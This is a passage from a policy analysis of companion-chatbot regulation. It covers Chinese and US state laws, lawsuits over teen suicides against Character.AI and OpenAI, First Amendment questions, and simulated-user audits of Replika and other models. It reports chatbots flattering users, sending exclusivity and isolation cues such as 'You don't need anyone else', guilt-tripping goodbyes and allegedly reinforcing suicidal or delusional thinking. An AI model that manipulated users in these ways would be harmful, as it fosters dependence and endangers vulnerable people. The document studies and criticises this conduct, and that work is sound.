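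Article 8 prohibits catering to users too much, "inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming users' real interpersonal relationships". If the "and" means that all these elements must be present, an official must show that a user's relationship with a real person suffered, which a single message will rarely cause. If each element is a separate offence, excessive catering alone is enough. The translation supports either reading, but even under the second, an official must judge how much catering is too much. This provision comes closer than any other in these laws to a pattern rule about a chatbot's own conduct, but it sets no numerical threshold or time period and doesn't define dependence.

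Article 10 applies earlier, to the goals that operators set for a service. Operators may not aim to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or cause addiction and dependence. An official could look for a breach without reading any conversations, by examining the measures a company uses to choose between versions of its model. A company that selected models for "user active seconds", the measure that Siddiqui and colleagues say Musk championed at xAI, would have to explain that choice. But companies seldom list dependence as a goal, and one that tracks daily return visits can describe them as a sign of usefulness, as OpenAI does.

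Article 18 requires an operator that discovers signs of overdependence or addiction in a user to remind that user conspicuously that the content comes from AI. The operator must also remind anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break to watch the time. A pattern of use triggers the first duty, but the operator responds with a pop-up. Given what Fraser and colleagues and Oduro found about reminders, a person who is already dependent on a chatbot probably knows it is AI and will learn nothing new from the pop-up.

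Article 19 is the most useful provision. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must let them leave promptly and may not use continued interaction to obstruct them. This covers both guilt-tripping and hints meant to keep the user talking, because the article prohibits obstructing the user's exit without specifying an emotional tactic.

Under Article 14, operators may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. An official can enforce the ban by checking the menu of characters, at least where the operator labels them honestly, but can't tell from the menu whether a teenager has gradually turned a virtual tutor into a virtual boyfriend. The draft would also have banned virtual relatives for elderly users. The final version dropped this, which was sensible because the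 needs of older people differed widely in the study by Meng and colleagues. The Measures also require security assessments of some services.

### Clauses that depend on repetition

Very few provisions are pattern rules in the strict sense. Most of those that mention time depend only on how long a user has been talking, regardless of what the chatbot has been sending. For example, a three-hour reminder appears whether the user has spent that time on chess practice or romance.

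The laws use repetition most clearly in their provisions on crises. Tobey and colleagues explain that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also specifies that when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving details of crisis services, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Legislators could write such rules because each sign is serious on its own, so nobody has to decide how many harmless messages add up to a harmful series. The repetition is also in the user's messages, and the operator breaks the rule by failing to respond.

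Several laws include a continuing relationship in their definition of the product. Washington's definition covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", and China's requires continuous emotional interaction. But once a chatbot meets Washington's definition, the law's list of prohibited techniques applies from the first message. The continuing relationship therefore affects which chatbots the law covers much more than what they may do.

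Australia, by contrast, barely addresses the relationship between user and chatbot. Its online-safety code, one of the measures that Fraser and colleagues compared, has applied to companion chatbots since March 2026 and aims to keep sexual material and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating from children. An inspector can test compliance with a set of prompts. The code targets the kind of content found in the worst messages in the delusion logs, such as encouragement of self-harm, but it would not cover the 25 exclusivity cues in the six-week case. New York's and Washington's laws would cover those cues if the user were a minor, mainly by banning each cue individually. China's rules might cover them for an adult if an official decided that together they induced dependence.

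A ban on each cue applies before the user becomes attached, and enforcing it doesn't require tracking a child's conversations for weeks. But the definition has to separate acceptable from unacceptable messages one at a time, including many borderline ones.

### Where encouragement becomes flattery

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot about her essay, and it replies, "I think you did a great job." The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of New York's bill, used a similar sentence to criticize the clause on personal opinions, which is still in the law. The reply might also count as flattery, which the law bans but doesn't define.

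Operators can train a chatbot to comply with the clause on opinions. It could write "The argument is clear and the second example is strong", which is more useful to the student and isn't framed as anyone's opinion. Flattery is harder to address, because whether praise is flattery depends on whether the essay deserves it. The same reply can be fair comment on one essay and sycophantic about another, so an inspector who sees only the reply cannot tell which it is.

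An inspector could test a chatbot for flattery by submitting 100 strong essays and 100 weak ones. If the chatbot called 95 of the strong essays and 90 of the weak ones excellent, users could learn almost nothing from its praise, whatever the merits of any particular reply. If it called 95 of the strong essays and only 15 of the weak ones excellent, most people would consider that encouragement with some mistakes. The test measures a tendency across many users, and a legislator could write it into a regulation with far less argument than a definition of flattery that has to fit every sentence.

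Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (February 2026) objects to "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" as vague terms. The libertarian think tank predicted that they would cause disputes over tone and intent and restrict harmless conversation. It asked for objective, testable rules about product features, and for a defence for operators that make certain disclosures and follow a crisis protocol. Legislators kept both phrases and did not add the defence. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data and AI policy, raised a similar doubt about New York's law, telling ABC News that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

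Reason Foundation is right that testable rules are better where they work. But the features it approves of most, disclosure and a crisis protocol, would not prohibit exclusivity cues. A chatbot could announce every hour that it is a machine and still tell a child that nobody else understands her. Some items on the same list are also vaguer than others. Few people would dispute that "don't tell your mother about this" encourages secrecy, so a legislature worried about uncertainty could keep the ban on encouraging secrecy and leave praise to regulations.

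### General-purpose assistants and the fight over definitions

Business groups have focused on which chatbots the laws cover. New York's definition covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. As written, that includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Replika. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, which rules out general assistants. No court or regulation has yet confirmed that the definition covers general assistants.

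The Business Council of New York State wanted the state to keep the definition in its 2025 companion law, which covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by retaining earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It warned that the new bill's broader definition would also cover homework tools, coding assistants and voice assistants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups. The Assembly still passed the bill unanimously.

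In its memo, the group objected to a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me" and to private lawsuits with punitive damages, neither of which is in the signed act. It also objected to the twelve-hour limit on memory, the clause on engagement, the attorney general's power to add features and the breadth of the definition, all of which remain. The term "covered AI companion" has replaced "advanced chatbot", but the key words of the definition are unchanged. These changes do not prove that lobbying caused the deletions, and a ban on "I" had obvious problems of its own. An advocacy group also helped shape the bill. According to the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media.

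Elsewhere, the scope has narrowed as bills moved forward. China's draft covered nearly any human-like AI with emotional interaction until officials required the interaction to be continuous. A Colorado Senate committee adopted the General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which exempts a feature inside another app if it isn't designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence. Tobey and colleagues count five states, including Colorado, with definitions broad enough to cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, although all but one of the twelve laws exempt business or other narrow uses.

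A definition that covered only products sold as companions would miss much of the problem, including most of the conversations in the delusion logs. But the memo's objection to the prohibitions has some merit. A ban on opinions makes some sense for a virtual girlfriend but very little for a chatbot that a student has asked to compare two novels. It would be better to cover general assistants with fewer prohibitions, starting with ones that even a coding assistant could obey without becoming less useful: bans on making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, encouraging secrecy and trying to isolate users.

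### Protection that mostly stops at 18

Washington's law entitles adults to periodic disclosure, a chatbot that does not claim to be human, and a crisis protocol, but it does not protect them from the eight manipulative techniques. Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve state laws added obligations for minors. New York's new law brings the count to eleven, leaving Rhode Island as the only exception.

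Children have less experience than adults, and the law restricts what companies may do to them in many other areas, so legislators did not need an experiment to justify protecting them first. But American legislators have mostly left adults unprotected, even though the research showing that these designs work was done on adults. Limiting the rules to minors does avoid part of the autonomy objection, since fewer people think a 13-year-old has a right to a companion chatbot that acts jealous.

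Laws for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. In Washington, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 on a general-purpose app may fall outside the list. New York's bill instead protects every user until an age check shows they are an adult. An adult who refuses the check must use a chatbot without opinions or memory of personal matters, which gives operators a strong reason to check everyone. Operators could also exclude anyone who might be under 18. The Business Council of New York State predicts something like this in its memo, warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools.

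Connecticut's law could produce the same result in a different way. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, an operator may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. With enough persistence, a user can get almost any language model to produce almost anything, so a strict court could find that no chatbot meets the test. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill with a comparable test because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Washington's "reasonable measures" standard avoids that danger because compliance depends on what the operator did.

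### A list of techniques or a duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose a duty of care that would require operators to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, even where no specific rule applies. The case for this duty is strongest where the laws' lists have gaps. For example, Washington's fourth item omits hints that a chatbot drops when a user says goodbye, because the drafters were thinking of guilt and loneliness. If an operator's own tests showed that these hints kept people from leaving, the operator would find it hard to defend them under a duty of care. What the duty requires would also change with a user's circumstances, such as after a bereavement, while a list of messages cannot adapt in this way. Fraser and colleagues do not limit the duty to children.

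The same breadth makes the duty hard to apply. An operator can foresee harm only if it knows something about what causes it, and the trials found no detectable damage to the average adult's mental health. An operator that sends 5 exclusivity cues per 100 messages could say truthfully that nobody knows whether 5 is dangerous or normal. A user's "best interests" are even harder to determine when the user values the attachment that the operator is supposed to protect them from. ITIF's warning about vague duties applies here too. A company that cannot tell what the duty requires may make its chatbot colder for everyone, or change nothing and wait to see whether anyone sues.

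China's Measures show how specific and broad rules might be combined. The rules on leaving and on two hours of use are specific, while Articles 8 and 10 let officials deal with what the specific rules miss. That discretion is also a reason for caution about copying the Measures, because the effects of a broad power over private conversation depend on who uses it. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content contrary to "core socialist values".

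An American or European legislature could borrow the structure of the debt-collection rule instead. The list would prohibit messages that are unacceptable even once. For the rest, an operator that tested for the listed techniques over long use and corrected what it found would be presumed to have met its duty. A user or regulator could rebut this by showing that the operator knew about a particular harm and carried on. This would give companies some of the certainty they ask for, but it is less than Fraser and colleagues want, because the burden of proof would fall on the user, who is least able to find out what the operator knew.

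## Lawsuits, enforcement and the free-speech objection

American law already has a rough version of the duty of care that Fraser and colleagues want. Negligence law can make a company pay for a foreseeable injury it carelessly causes, and product-liability law lets people sue over a defective design. Neither requires anyone to define an exclusivity cue in advance. Families began bringing such claims against chatbot companies in 2024, but none seems to have reached a verdict.

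### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Garcia attributes his death to extensive, intimate conversations with the app's characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). According to her complaint, he gradually withdrew to his bedroom, gave up basketball, and wrote in a journal that he was in love with a character modelled on one from *Game of Thrones*.

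Some of the alleged messages were dangerous on their own. According to the complaint, when he expressed doubts about a suicide plan, the character told him they were no reason not to go through with it. An output rule would cover that message. On his last night, the character asked him to "come home" to her, which would be harmless in most romance stories. A filter would need his earlier messages to detect the danger. Transcripts also need checking, because Character.AI said in 2024 that he had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit.

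In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer-protection law (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused his death.

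Nobody will now make one in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with similar suits. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The parties did not publish the terms and, as far as is known, did not admit fault. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), but how much the settlement contributed to those troubles is unknown.

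### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved. According to the complaint, it told him that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend", which is almost a textbook exclusivity cue.

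The parents also cite OpenAI's own records, which they say show that its moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, with flags rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. No message in the invented six-week case came near the filter's threshold, but in Adam's case, if the complaint is right, the filter worked and the company did not respond as the flags increased. Oregon's requirement to intervene further when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts is aimed at this kind of failure.

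The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This count is less informative because it could include messages urging him to call a crisis line, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, but neither shows how many messages encouraged suicide.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it blamed misuse of the product and said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. But on the day the family sued, it conceded in a published statement that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by short tests, though it does not prove that the safeguards degraded in Adam's chats.

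Outsiders cannot yet check the two accounts against the full transcripts. OpenAI (2025) says that it submitted them to the court under seal, that the family has since chosen to keep only some sealed, and that the court will decide what becomes public.

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with other suits over ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share, but it doesn't decide who was at fault. As of early December 2026, the court seems not to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally sound.

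In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits headed for the same court. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. A lawyer for his family describes "months of philosophical conversations", while his father speaks of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". Both descriptions may be right, but a pattern rule that required a large number of messages could miss a few conversations over three months.

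Another case concerns harm to someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, and his family blames ChatGPT for reinforcing his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge allowed both suits to continue in April 2026. The ruling addressed the overlap between the suits and did not decide what caused the deaths.

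### What one death can establish

These cases provide evidence that could not come from trials on adults. If the transcripts are authentic, they show that products on the market sent exclusivity cues to a suicidal teenager over several months. They also suggest a plausible mechanism, in which the chatbot becomes the user's main confidant, discourages other relationships, and then fails when someone else might have helped.

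Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot, and 8 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year whatever the chatbot wrote. That would be about 800 deaths a year, and some of those teenagers would leave transcripts full of distress. If the chatbot also caused 50 deaths and prevented 100, families could sue over the 50, but the people it saved would not appear in any court record.

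The cause of a single death is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. A jury can still decide that a product was a substantial factor, as juries do in cases about medicines and cars. But its decision, like the Los Angeles verdict on social media, would not give a regulator a number to put in a rule.

### What regulators have acted on

Regulators have mostly used laws that don't require them to prove dependence. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, when it was worried about the app's influence on children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective age checks although it said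 the app excluded minors. Luka could have fixed these faults without making Replika's messages any less possessive.

Two complaints to the FTC in 2025 came from advocacy groups. In January, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project accused Replika of deceptive advertising and of a design that fosters emotional dependence. In June, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform that posed as licensed therapists and promised confidentiality. Such complaints ask the FTC to investigate and decide nothing themselves. (The FTC has separately ordered several companies to supply information about their companion chatbots.)

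Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot-harm case by a state. The state criticises the app's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It also alleges that the company exploited children's data, a claim brought under a privacy law that had been in force for eight days, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. If a company goes bankrupt, private suits against it normally pause, but a state can continue a case to enforce its consumer laws. The state cannot simply collect any money it wins, however.

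In May, the Pennsylvania governor's administration sued the same company to stop its characters "posing as licensed professionals" (Downard, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*). A single false claim to hold a medical licence would support that suit, so the case is about content. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the Florida suit to give other plaintiffs a model and lawmakers a list of conduct to consider banning, even if Florida loses.

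The states have cooperated most widely over the sale of Character.AI's records. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to terms that would have given the buyer users' chat histories. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). Giella also says the data include risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to some users. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. Other users' histories will transfer with the app if the court approves the sale after a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

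| Action | What it mainly turns on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Replika's maker | Data and age checks | Fine of €5 million |
| FTC complaint about Replika | Design and advertising | Request for an investigation |
| FTC complaint about therapist characters | Content and promises of privacy | Request for an investigation |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Design and children's data | Suit filed, no judgment reported |
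| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Content | Suit filed, no judgment reported |
| States' objection to the sale of chats | Data | Hearing due on 7 and 8 December |

The only completed penalty in the table is for failures of data protection and age checks, but officials have also shown interest in patterns of conduct. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies asking for better safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. A ban on sycophancy would have to define it clearly enough for a court to enforce, which a letter does not.

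### Whether chatbot output is speech

A company facing a statute or a lawsuit in the United States can argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The amendment limits damages awards as well as legislation, because a large award can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. Character.AI made this argument when it moved to dismiss Garcia. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes that motion as the first to seek dismissal of any of the chatbot suits.

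Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, leaving the question open for later in the case. Her ruling was less final than the headline "product, not speech" suggests. She also let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeal court could consider her ruling, which does not bind other judges.

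One argument against First Amendment protection for a chatbot's replies is that nobody chose the words. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. The argument is stronger for a reply the operator didn't expect than for one that follows instructions its employees wrote. In April 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing a model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. A court that accepted this argument could protect choices made in training.

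The argument from users' rights does not depend on whether a machine can speak. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Bloomberg Government that without free-speech protection, a state could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Such a law would restrict what people can read, whoever or whatever wrote it. Courts will therefore probably protect much chatbot output eventually, and a legislature would be unwise to rely on the open question in Garcia.

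### Bans on flattery and emotional appeals

If the output is protected, the next issue is whether a law restricts it because of its content. A ban on flattery does, since an inspector has to read the message to see whether it praises the user. The ban could even favour one viewpoint, because it would let a chatbot call an essay terrible but not wonderful. Bans on exclusivity cues and guilt-laden goodbyes have the same problem. So does a pattern rule that sets a numerical limit, because a cap of 4 exclusivity cues per 100 messages still treats messages differently according to what they say.

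Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression. Legislators regulating chatbots have better experiments in some respects, but those experiments studied adults, and most of the American bans protect minors. The clearest effect, attachment, may also not be a serious enough injury to establish a compelling interest.

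States have a stronger case in a few areas. Misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection, so a ban on hidden advertisements should survive, and a ban on pleas to keep a subscription has a reasonable chance. States also have wide power to keep sexual material from minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites under a less demanding test. Courts have no comparable history of letting states keep flattery from children.

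A rule that enforces the user's instructions may be the legally safest way to regulate how chatbots respond to goodbyes. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them mail. The recipient, rather than the government, decided what was unwelcome. A law could similarly require a chatbot to stop asking someone to stay once the person has said they are leaving. It would cover hints as well as guilt trips, and lawmakers would not have to declare either harmful in general.

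No company seems to have challenged a companion-chatbot statute as of early December 2026. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that such laws repeat the mistakes of social media laws that judges have blocked. New York's and Washington's main restrictions begin on 1 January 2027, so a challenge could come soon. xAI did sue over a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images, but that law regulates outputs and doesn't concern companion chatbots. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge questioned why a company seeking urgent relief had waited three months.

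### Notifications, memory and time limits

Lawmakers might hope to avoid this trouble by regulating design features, but the litigation over California's law on "addictive feeds" has had mixed results. It began when NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked a federal court to block the law, in a suit that Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) describes. In December 2024, the judge left the limits on personalised feeds in place but blocked the limits on notifications. One objection was that the law restricted notifications from social media apps at night and during school hours but let other apps interrupt the same children.

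A law restricting night-time notifications could therefore still be challenged in court, even though the notifications are easy to count. A law that covered only companion chatbots would be open to the same objection. Legislators could apply the restriction to all apps, or require operators to stop sending notifications after a user has ignored several or switched them off.

On appeal in September 2025, the Ninth Circuit again declined to block the feed limits as a whole because NetChoice had not shown that every feed the law covered was expressive. But the court blocked a requirement to hide the number of "likes" by default, which it treated as a restriction on content, so even a small design feature can count as speech if a rule targets the information it conveys.

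Even the favourable part of the decision does not fully apply to chatbots. A limit on personalised feeds changes only how the platform selects videos and leaves every video available. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the model writes it for that user, so banning the model from writing it removes the message altogether.

Memory rules face a similar difficulty. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated limits on using prescription records for marketing as limits on speech, especially because Vermont had singled out one use and one group of users. New York's clause on old confidences singles out health, well-being and personal matters, so an operator could argue that it restricts conversation by subject. A requirement to offer a working delete control would leave the choice to the user and be easier to defend, though it would protect fewer people.

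Limits on session length do not depend on what anyone says, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would have to show that the limit serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A one-hour cap would stop a useful conversation about grief as well as a manipulative one, and the state would have no experiment to justify setting the limit at one hour. A dismissible break reminder would restrict much less speech.

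Reminders instead raise a question of compelled speech. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over warning labels. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the labels as making websites speak for the state. Courts are more tolerant of required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" should qualify, but "This chatbot may damage your relationships" is much easier to dispute on current evidence.

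The case law is still changing, and judges disagree so much about social media feeds that they are unlikely to agree quickly about chatbots. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about the state's limits on minors' use of social media. Masnick's *Netchoice stories* criticises the majority for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring research with more complicated findings. NetChoice has also challenged New York's law on addictive feeds, according to Dickerson's *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (2026).

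### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs also have to overcome a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum whose users post something defamatory, for instance. The defence is weaker for a chatbot's operator because the operator's own model writes the replies. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, since users wrote many of its characters. However, it did not use Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia, and no court seems to have decided whether the law covers a chatbot's replies.

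Claims over design try to avoid that question. Their model is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on the content of any message. Judge Carolyn Kuhl used similar reasoning in the Los Angeles litigation over social media. According to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, she said plaintiffs may proceed if they do not seek "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist".

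Plaintiffs can bring the claim as negligence instead of product liability. According to the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), Judge Kuhl had rejected the product-liability claims in 2023 and let negligence go forward. In Garcia, Judge Conway accepted product liability, but only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas or expressions in it. Missing age checks count as defects in the app. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* lists human-like design, persistent memory and interactions that promote engagement among the features plaintiffs now cite. It also describes a federal case in New York in which the judge dismissed claims of addiction to a platform because state law required a physical injury. A claim by someone who became dependent on a chatbot and lost touch with friends might fail for the same reason.

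The line between design and expression is also less clear for a chatbot than for Snapchat's speed filter. The filter could tempt a driver to speed regardless of what the accompanying message said. A chatbot with the same memory, notifications and friendly voice that talked only about chess would have caused few of the alleged harms. Judge Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning may be enough for a missing age check, which let a child into the conversation, but it works less well for a complaint that the chatbot was too affectionate.

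Persona instructions can support both a plaintiff's case and a company's free-speech defence. xAI employees wrote that Ani should be extremely jealous, so a plaintiff who obtains the instructions can attribute the jealousy to the company. But xAI could argue that writing them was authorship, like a novelist deciding that a character should be jealous. If jealousy instead emerges because training rewarded replies that kept people talking, the company has a weaker claim that it is expressing anything, but the plaintiff has to trace the behaviour through reward signals and test results that the company holds.

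## Testing chatbots with simulated users over many sessions

Outsiders can open an account and talk to the chatbot, even though most will never see the reward signals and test results that a plaintiff can demand in court. In a simulated-user audit, a second language model can play the user, so the auditor doesn't need company data or vulnerable volunteers.

### An outside audit of Replika

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the live Replika app. Language models drafted profiles of nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or, in one case, "incel" beliefs, and a clinical psychologist chose the most convincing versions. As a check, the model playing each user filled in standard psychological questionnaires and scored in the severe or clinical range for the intended condition.

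Researchers can't connect directly to Replika's model, so Juneja and Lomidze automated a web browser to chat with it. Companion apps can treat new accounts differently, so the simulated user began each account with 40 exchanges on topics such as family, work and hobbies. It then raised a series of risky situations, each for up to 15 turns. Another model checked every message before it went to Replika and sent out-of-character messages back to be rewritten.

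GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. It labelled none harmful when depressed users described active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% when they talked about withdrawing from other people. One of these read, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Testing only crisis responses would have missed these replies. But the 46.9% seems to represent 15 of 32 replies to just two accounts, so another pair might have produced a very different figure. The same procedure on Character.AI gave an overall rate of 35.7%.

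Accounts for invented people may break an app's terms of use. Juneja and Lomidze cite American court decisions and Justice Department guidance to defend good-faith research, but an operator can still close the accounts.

### Adding weeks to the audit

Juneja and Lomidze measured how Replika handled each situation, not whether its behaviour changed over time. To catch the invented chatbot whose exclusivity cues rose from 1 to 8 per 100 messages, an auditor would have to extend their method:

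1. Write profiles of lonely users and of otherwise similar users with plenty of friends, so that there is something to compare.
2. Leave memory and notifications on, and have each account talk to the chatbot most days for six weeks. This has to happen in real time, because an app decides when to send a re-engagement prompt by the clock.
3. Create the same moments in the first and last weeks, in the same words: a goodbye, a plan to see friends, and an absence of three days.
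4. Have people label a sample of the replies without knowing which week they came from. If an AI judge agrees with them closely enough, it can label the rest.
5. Compare the early replies with the late ones.

An app update in week five could look like escalation. To tell the two apart, the auditor can open a new batch of accounts every week. If new accounts also start receiving more cues in week five, the product has changed for everyone. If only the older accounts do, the length of the relationship is the more likely explanation.

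### Tests within one conversation

Most published tests are much shorter than a simulation of many sessions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models on 16 scripted cases of growing delusion, each 12 turns long. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI user discuss conspiracies and delusions with ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time.

Even a few extra turns expose more failures. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions while a simulated user pressed them towards harmful conduct such as control or manipulation. On average, the models misbehaved in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Only 16.4% of the failures in the seven-turn conversations came at the first turn.

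A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so those figures do not show that risk builds up. About 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations failed at the first turn. If the risk had stayed at 4.6% for each later turn, 28% would have failed by the seventh, which is almost exactly what happened. The failures came somewhat earlier than a constant risk would predict. The result is a good reason to run longer tests, but it is consistent with regulating individual outputs as well as interaction patterns.

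*HRGuard* addresses accumulation more directly, although it concerns assistants that help a user manipulate someone else, not chatbots that manipulate their own users. It scores each turn for risk and keeps a running total:

new total = 0.85 × old total + score for this turn

The tool intervenes if one turn scores 5 or more, if the total reaches 6, or if it detects certain severe kinds of conduct. Four turns that score 2 each would bring the total to 6.4, so the tool would intervene even though no single turn reached 5. But if every turn scored below 0.9, the total would never reach 6, however long the conversation lasted, because old points fade as fast as new ones arrive. A regulator who wrote a pattern rule this way would have to choose how quickly old points fade.

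The researchers tested the tool on 1,000 five-turn conversations. Across four models, about 2% of conversations still contained harmful help when *HRGuard* checked the model's replies, compared with 27% under the best of three general-purpose filters that judged each turn separately. The running total probably explains little of this difference, because the check usually fired by the second turn and a version that looked only at single turns fired about as often. The check's labels, which were written for manipulation in relationships, may matter more.

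### Tests across sessions

Very few tests follow a simulated user from one day to the next. The main one is *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the only long-term simulation Liao and colleagues cited when they reviewed earlier tests of companions.

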